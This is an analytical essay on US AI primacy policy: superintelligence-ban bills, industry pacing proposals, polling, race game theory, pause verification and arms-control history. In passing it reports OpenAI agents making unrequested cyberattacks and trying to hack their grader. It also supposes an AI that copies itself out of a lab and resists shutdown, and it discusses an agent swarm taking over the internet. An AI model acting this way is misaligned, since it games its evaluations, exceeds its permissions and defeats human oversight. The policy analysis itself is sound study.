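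Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce may leave little time for AI. Even a written definition of an incident, or an agreed text on military decisions, would give outsiders a promise they could hold both governments to.

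## How firmly is the doctrine held in American politics?

The last two administrations, one from each party, wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, and most critics of Donald Trump's AI policy want that too. These critics mainly object to companies racing to develop AI without binding rules. Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further. His bill would permanently ban superintelligence whether or not China did the same, but it has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

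### What Biden wanted

Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described something close to primacy in September 2022. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of the best AI chips to China.

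Biden's national-security memorandum of October 2024 applied the same thinking to AI. Its first objective was for America to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The others were to use AI for national security and to build international rules for it. The memorandum warned that the country could lose ground to its rivals if the government was slow to adopt AI. It also told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before their release. But it set no limit on how capable a model could be, so it did not prohibit companies from building superintelligence.

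Trump removed some of the conditions in 2025. Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests, though it never required them to stop. Trump revoked the order. American officials also turned against global governance of AI and began to describe their goal as "dominance" rather than "leadership".

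Much of American AI policy stayed the same from Biden to Trump. Both administrations restricted exports of advanced chips, though Trump later allowed some sales that Biden had not. Both wanted more data centres and more AI in the armed forces, and both relied on voluntary testing. If primacy means only staying first, the doctrine has survived a change of party. Trump has been much more hostile than Biden to binding rules and international bodies. But Biden's officials never had to choose between safety and keeping the whole of the lead, so it is hard to say what they would have done.

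### Conservatives who distrust the technology companies

The critics differ a great deal in what they would limit.

| Critic | Main demand | Kind of limit | Is primacy rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon, populist conservative | The prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence | Safety-contingent ban | Only for superintelligence, until the conditions are met |
| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | Compulsory government testing | Guardrails | No |
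| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, on the left | A ban on superintelligence, and a halt to advanced AI until rules exist | Permanent ceiling and temporary pause | Yes, where it would require superintelligence |
| Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat | Inspections and safety standards agreed with China | Guardrails | No |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Slower progress, checked by outsiders | Temporary slowdown, partly dependent on China | No |

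Populist conservatives tend to see the AI companies as too powerful and too careless about workers and children. Bannon is also a long-standing China hawk. He can want both a ban on superintelligence and an American lead in every other kind of AI without contradiction, though the ban in the Statement he signed does not depend on China.

Hawley, who represents Missouri, has tried to restrain both American companies and China. In January 2025 he proposed cutting off most AI trade and research ties with China. That September, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

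The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentions superintelligence but does not ban it. It would have the department advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and suggest ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. A nationalised laboratory could still build superintelligence, so a firm believer in primacy might support nationalisation.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

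Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. The prohibition would be permanent, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It has no safety test that a developer could pass and does not depend on China, although a later Congress could repeal it.

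The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the name suggests. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

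Casar highlighted another prohibition, on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Banning precursors answers the objection that nobody can measure superintelligence until it exists. But today's models can deceive people in some circumstances, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted it. Under a strict interpretation, companies might have to withdraw products they already sell.

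The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

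Sanders's main fear is that superintelligence could act independently of human control. He also told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and could endanger democratic institutions and the financial system. Some people in the industry agree with him. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

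On China, Sanders points to Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist who still negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop anyone else from building it. Primacy's supporters use export controls to keep China behind America, whereas Sanders and Casar would use them to hold every country to the same limit. The domestic ban would not depend on an international agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without one.

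Some people who share Sanders's worries did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the news by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

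### What Amodei asked for

The September 2026 calls to slow down followed a more cautious request in July. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. One signer, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* by thezvi, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

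On 12 September Amodei said it was time to slow down, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

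He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could check its training methods and safety promises as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination could be legally difficult without government help.
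3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

For the third step, Amodei suggested several possible agreements with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes them as increasingly difficult, from a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, through shared testing before release, to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

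None of this would stop AI at a particular level. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also said the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. That depends on how fast China advances. If America were six months ahead and slowed to half speed for a year while China advanced at America's old pace, the lead would be gone by the end of the year. It would last longer if China were moving more slowly, which is why Amodei also wants to keep export controls.

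In November, Amodei (2026) made his disagreement with a ban explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set a speed limit so that AI could not fully take over its own improvement, and would pace overall progress at the frontier. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position is close to primacy with guardrails, though a binding speed limit would be far stricter than anything Trump has accepted.

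Amodei had already sided with Trump on the race itself. After meeting officials in December 2025, he stressed "the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race" (Jones 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. That power would not necessarily let the government stop a company from building such a model.

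Elon Musk endorsed the September essay with "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also accept independent evaluators (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Their support makes it harder to dismiss the idea as one company's scheme, but they may disagree on how much to slow down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the public should trust the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that slow everyone down equally, which is a good reason to give evaluators and regulators real independence. Karpf also takes the danger seriously, and thinks a race among companies with few restraints is likely to lead to terrible outcomes.

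### The White House accord

Trump had already rejected the calls to slow down when he met the executives on 29 September. He left the meeting with a voluntary accord signed by himself, Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

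The accord gave Amodei a weaker version of his first step. An auditor who reviews a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works in its laboratory every day. Some companies were already doing part of what they promised. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the accord does not limit the rate of progress, and Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. He also said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

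One sentence in the accord does leave room for binding rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump was much less open to restrictions in his other remarks that day, saying he would "never stifle" the technology and that the race with China had no second place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

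After the meeting, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. Companies can evidently slow down without a law, but a company that does so alone may lose customers to competitors.

### Congress and the midterm elections

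Concern about AI grew faster in Congress than agreement on what to do about it. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing one for an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill, Hawley's safety bill or Sanders's ban.

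The Sanders–Casar bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

AI probably affected the midterm campaign most immediately through data centres, which had provoked opposition from voters in both parties. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November vote. Voters can oppose a data centre over electricity costs without objecting to America leading in AI, but enough local refusals would make it harder to build the computing power the Action Plan calls for.

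The industry also spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. The two camps disagreed about regulation, but neither asked voters to give up American leadership.

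Sanders wanted superintelligence itself to be an election issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now", he said (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Some possible 2028 presidential candidates had begun to talk about regulation. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

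### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show strong support for caution, but the wording matters a great deal.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | Over 3,000 US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | About four in five said yes |
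| AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 2026 | US adults | How concerned they are about AI's environmental effects | 53% extremely or very concerned, up from 41% in 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe with people who never would, so it doesn't measure how many want a permanent ceiling. The institute also campaigns for a ban, whereas Gallup's partner, a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness, has if anything the opposite interest. That makes the support for slower development in Gallup's poll more convincing.

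About four in five people in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans therefore want both the lead and the rules, as Amodei does. The three polls don't show which they would choose if they could not have both, because none included a question about whether America should slow down if China did not.

An earlier poll came closer to that question. In mid-2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats chose caution. But "careful" and "controlled" are attractive words, and the institute did not mention in the question that China might get there first. Support for caution would probably be lower if it had,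 but these results don't show by how much.

### Which part of the doctrine is vulnerable?

The opposition mainly threatens Trump's preference for voluntary rules at home, which has critics in both parties and in the companies it is supposed to help. Most of the public also seems to want stricter rules. If Congress passed Hawley's testing requirement or Amodei's five principles, American policy would change considerably, but Hawley and Amodei would still expect the United States to stay ahead of China.

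Strict domestic rules could still reduce the American lead, and people who support both primacy and regulation would then have to decide which matters more to them. Amodei has partly answered this by saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", but Trump has shown no sign of accepting even a small loss.

Only a ban on superintelligence challenges the doctrine itself, because it would bind the United States even if a rival was about to overtake it. Support for a ban stretches from Sanders to Bannon, which is unusual in American politics. But Bannon has endorsed a ban that scientists and the public could eventually lift, while Sanders has proposed one that they could not.

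## Could the doctrine accept a pause that depends on China?

A government committed to primacy could accept a pause that China also kept, because the United States could stay ahead if both countries stopped. It would want such a pause only if it thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify one, and would stick to it only if it could tell whether China was cheating. Trump has likened warnings of catastrophe to a hoax, and nobody has yet installed the equipment needed to check whether China is complying.

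### A two-country game

Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one builds alone, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gain and loss average out to 0. But building can end in a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. For now, assume the catastrophe is equally likely whether one country builds or both do.

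| Chance of catastrophe | What the rival does | Average payoff from racing | Average payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Holds back | 4.5 | 0 |
| 5% | Races | −5 | −14.5 |
| 20% | Holds back | −12 | 0 |
| 20% | Races | −20 | −28 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a country that builds alone has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, which averages 4.5. That is better than the 0 it would get if neither country raced. Racing is also better if the rival races, because a country that holds back loses the race and still suffers any catastrophe. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and average −5, although both would prefer 0.

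At 20%, building alone has an average payoff of −12, so a country does best to hold back if its rival does. But if the rival races, racing is still better. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, in which each side would stop if it could count on the other to stop.

The tipping point is the chance of catastrophe, *p*, at which building alone is worth 0. That happens when 10(1 − *p*) = 100*p*, so *p* is 1/11, or about 9%. Above 9%, each country does best by copying the other, which is why restraint under primacy tends to depend on what the rival does. The more a government cares about winning, the higher the tipping point. If victory were worth 50 and defeat −50, it would be about 33%, so a firm believer in primacy needs evidence of a higher chance of catastrophe before even a matched pause looks attractive.

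A government also doesn't need to be certain that its rival is holding back. With the original numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival is doing the same is above (1 − *p*)/(10*p*), where *p* is the risk of catastrophe. This threshold is 90% when the risk is 10%, but only 40% when the risk is 20%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, American officials may be underestimating the chance that China would hold back.

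The assumption that a second racer adds no risk favours racing. Suppose the risk is 20% when the rival builds alone. If joining the race would raise it above 28%, holding back is better even while the rival races. That could easily happen if a close race made both sides careless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses a similar game between two states, in which the costs of a race can also outweigh the benefits of winning.

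### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careless teams become when they race to build AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. The model includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

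When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.3, it can be completely safe and still win. For two teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% when enmity is 1 and 42% when it is 0.5.

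The model supports the claim that a long lead lets the leader be careful. But it suggests that officials will take more risks with the same lead if they regard a Chinese victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. At an enmity of 1, the risk for the same two teams is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, compared with 67% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners. Inspections would show each country how close the other was, but this result doesn't necessarily count against them, because no team in the model can decline to build. When countries can hold back, information about a rival can make it safe to do so.

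### Proposals that fit this logic

Several proposals would restrain the United States without asking it to stop while China carried on indefinitely.

| Proposal | What starts the restraint | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending a lead on safety | The leader decides that its next system needs more safety work | The work succeeds, or the rival catches up |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Government safety institutes judge that AI is too close to escaping control | For a particular model, its developer shows that the risk is low enough |
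| Plan A | The United States and China make a deal after a series of alarming events | Researchers solve alignment, or the deal collapses |
| Deterrence by sabotage | A country sees a rival's project as an imminent threat | The threat stops being credible, or verified agreements replace it |

#### Spending a lead

Spending a lead on a pause is the easiest of these for a believer in primacy to accept, because it needs no agreement with China and the United States can stay ahead throughout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, there is less to pick up, so a paused leader may stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. This helps the case for a short pause, though the follower's own research would still close the gap eventually.

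#### A treaty with a trigger

In November 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine. The countries that signed, including at least the United States and China, would agree in advance to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Developers could still build a more general system if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which according to the proposal is the level society accepts for nuclear reactors.

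A later version, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), describes the mechanism in more detail. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits during development, as often as government safety institutes decided. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure that the developer paused.

Supporters of such a treaty think it also deals with uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that countries can sign now because the limits would apply only once a serious threat was near. Signing early would be easier than negotiating in a crisis, but the limits would take effect just when the leader was closest to winning and most tempted to dispute the finding that a threat was near. The proposal also relies on public institutes being independent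 of the companies. It barely addresses their independence from governments, although the American institute, now called CAISI, belongs to an administration that wants to win.

The proposers wrote in 2024 that all existing AI was far below the level that would trigger a halt. Because AI now does so much AI research, an institute that took the 0.002% figure seriously might want to stop some training as soon as the treaty came into force. A government that would race at a 5% risk is unlikely to accept a standard that strict.

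#### Plan A

*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it as a year-by-year story, but they call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it but is not a listed author, explains its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

In the story, after several "Mythos moments", named after a powerful Anthropic model, the US government concludes in the late 2020s that it is losing control of the situation. It cannot slow down alone without giving China an advantage, so the president proposes joint regulation. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep developing and selling AI under a capability ceiling,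 which both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate.

In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as capable as the top human geniuses. They keep these systems in sealed, constantly monitored data centres and use them to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows around 2040, though Alexander thinks the world should wait until 2100 if the AI systems report that they need that long to be sure. Plan A therefore combines a rival-contingent deal with a safety test, but it is still a plan to build superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have proposed something closer to a safety-contingent ban, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can go ahead safely.

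The plan assumes that America makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interest. It explains at length why China would agree but gives much less attention to why a real American president would, so it is weak evidence that the doctrine could accept such a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains in detail how each side would monitor the other but gives almost no procedure for making joint decisions. The two governments would have to agree each time they raised the ceiling, and the country that expected to benefit more would usually want to raise it sooner.

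#### The threat of sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. When a great power sees that superintelligence is about to give a rival overwhelming strength, they expect it to sabotage the rival's project, perhaps with a cyberattack and in the worst case by bombing data centres. If every power knows this, none has much reason to seek such an advantage.

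Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that the clearest red line is AI research that runs without people. They want governments to discuss such lines in advance and agree on a series of escalating responses, so that a country would get warnings before it was attacked. They intend the scheme to last "some years", until countries can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

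Critics object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that in the game the risk of catastrophe is 5% and sabotage would stop a lone builder half the time. If the builder lost only the project, building would still be worth 2.25 on average, which is better than holding back. If being stopped also lowered its payoff by 5, the average would fall to −0.25, and holding back would be slightly better. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country determined to race would lose more than one that stopped, since it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would face further escalation.

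Countries would also need to know when to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that each government must believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, can recognise an attempt to build it, and would risk a war to stop it. He notes that states have rarely launched preventive attacks, even when they might have made strategic sense, and doubts that a few months of delay would achieve much. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions how well rivals could see each other's progress. A country that misjudges a rival's progress could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

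The scheme only partly fits American primacy. Washington might like being able to threaten a Chinese project, but Beijing could threaten American ones too, and Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like escalation. American officials would therefore have to leave some of their country's most valuable technology open to attack.

### Why the leader refuses and the follower cannot stop

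On 26 September 2026, two days after meeting Xi in Washington, Trump described how the country in the lead sees such bargains. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was speaking about cooperation in general, but he also said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

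His reasoning makes sense if the risk is low and the lead is secure. In a version of the game where one country has an 80% chance of winning the race and the risk of catastrophe is 5%, racing is worth 0.7 to the leader on average, slightly more than the 0 it would get from a mutual halt. The leader would therefore turn down even a deal that nobody could break. The follower would accept a mutual halt, because it can expect −10.7 from the race. But if the leader refuses, the follower is still better off racing than stopping alone, which would give it −14.5.

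Once the risk is above about 6%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning also prefers the halt. Above the 9% tipping point, even a leader certain of winning would prefer to stop if its rival did. So a large lead makes a deal harder only while the leader thinks the danger is small. If Trump thought the risk was 20%, he could keep all his views about China and still want a pause.

The two countries would also have to agree on where to stop. A freeze at today's levels would leave China permanently behind, while a common ceiling that China could reach would produce a tie, which counts as failure under primacy. Alexander says one reason for China to accept Plan A is that China is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The prospect of a tie also makes the plan hard to sell in Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Beijing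 would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, and that verification cannot save a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. He also thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer less capable AI that they control.

A bargain is most likely when both governments think the risk is high and the leader doubts that its lead will last. A president who expected, as Lifland and colleagues do, that China would steal the most advanced American models would give up less by trading away the lead while it still had value. The United States could also offer China things other than parity in frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes trade and sharing the benefits of AI as the most promising incentives.

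### What inspectors would have to check

The September dialogue and incident channel give neither country a way to inspect the other, so verification would have to be built almost from nothing. Chips are the natural thing to monitor because training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of them in large data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers ways to check where chips are, who is using them and whether they are being used for a prohibited purpose. It focuses on methods that governments could put in place in about a year. These are meant for export controls but could also help to monitor an international agreement.

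Finding chips is probably the easier part. Governments can follow sales through customs and financial records, look for data centres from above and send inspectors. Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder, since neither country wants to show the other its models or its customers' data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, describes a scheme in which governments would install dedicated monitoring hardware in data centres. They would also build a data centre that both sides trusted, where software could check records from the monitored sites without revealing their secrets. The report concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within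 a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander more optimistically estimates one to two years for the technology in Plan A.

Some cheating would go undetected. By the plan's calculations, if China hid 1.5% of its chips, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory at less than 10%. A reader of its blog objected that China would benefit even if the secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed America down. The objection is fair about motives, but China would have to accept the same ceiling and open almost all its data centres to American inspectors.

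A more serious weakness is that chip restrictions work only while superintelligence needs many chips. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that researchers could find and publish a much more efficient method that ran on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that the plan tries to slow such research, and that a stricter alternative, Plan S, might be even better. Inspectors can count chips in a building far more easily than they can tell what a small group of researchers has discovered. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check limits on research itself, but warns that publishing inspection methods could help people evade them.

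#### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Even a well-monitored pause may become less stable over time. Gan finds that cooperation can hold as long as both countries find it worth the cost to monitor enough to discourage cheating. But if computing power keeps growing, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In his calculations, verified and matched safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on his assumptions, but both fall well short of the decade in Plan A.

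Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a related criticism. Under Plan A, progress in AI software pauses around 2030 while total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, developers could start an intelligence explosion with about 10,000 times as much computing power as when they stopped. Plan A would let each country destroy the other's chips if the deal failed. This could return both sides to roughly where they started, but each government would have to trust its rival not to destroy its chips while the deal still held. Limiting the growth of computing power would be simpler, though it would clash with the Action Plan's aim of building data centres as fast as possible.

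A badly designed pause could leave the world in more danger than before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a simple slowdown could use up a country's lead and political will before the safety work was done, though its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

### What kind of warning could change the calculation

If American leaders think the risk is below the tipping point, a single event might change their minds. Suppose a president believes there is a 90% chance that alignment is fairly easy and the risk of catastrophe is only 2%, and a 10% chance that it is hard and the risk is 40%. The overall risk is 5.8%, so racing looks worthwhile. Then an AI system does something that is four times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. The chance that alignment is hard rises to about 31% and the overall risk to about 14%, which is enough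 to make a matched pause better than racing.

The most persuasive event would be one that officials in both countries could examine and could not easily blame on a human attacker or a careless company. An example would be an AI system that secretly copied itself out of a laboratory and resisted shutdown. A cyberattack that used AI might have the opposite effect, because each government could conclude that it needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

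Amodei cited the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents when he called for a slowdown, but this did not persuade Trump, who responded by talking about hoaxes. Trump may have thought the attacks were minor, or that they showed only that one company had made a mistake. A worse incident could change his view, or his successor's, but it might also do irreversible harm before anyone could respond.

Preparations to verify a pause need to start before there is a warning. If verification takes between one and a few years to set up and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a president who waited for a frightening event would have no reliable way to check a Chinese promise to pause. Washington can start much of the work without deciding whether it wants a pause, because the same verification tools could help enforce its export controls.

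## Has the United States accepted permanent limits on weapons it led in?

The United States has permanently given up one kind of weapon, biological weapons, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 and set no end date. His advisers thought they had little military use, and the country already had nuclear weapons. When the United States valued a weapon more, it usually accepted limits that would expire, that it could withdraw from, or that mainly restricted other countries.

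| Limit | What it capped | What could end it | Did it depend on the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Two years' notice, taking effect at the end of 1936 or later | Yes |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | All national nuclear weapons | Nothing | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The number of countries with nuclear weapons | A vote after 25 years; no end date since 1995, but members can withdraw | Both superpowers kept their weapons |
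| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | All American biological weapons | A later president's decision | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All members' biological weapons | No end date, but members can withdraw | On paper, though the United States stayed in despite Soviet cheating |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | No end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice | Yes |

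### A tie with Britain and an offer to give up the bomb

In 1916 Congress approved a building programme meant to give the United States a navy second to none. By 1921 the country could afford to outbuild Britain, which had the world's largest fleet. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes instead invited the naval powers to Washington and offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, built or under construction, if the others made cuts too. The treaty they signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of such ships each, and Japan 315,000.

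Under primacy, an agreed tie with Britain would count as failure. But few American officials expected a war with Britain, and the United States kept a lead of ten to six over Japan, the likelier enemy. Japan also gained, as the historian John Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), because the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan much stronger in its own region. Japan still came to resent the ratio. It gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

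The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up far more. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had sent to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, and no country could veto its own punishment for cheating. This is the closest an American government has come to offering a permanent limit on its most important military technology.

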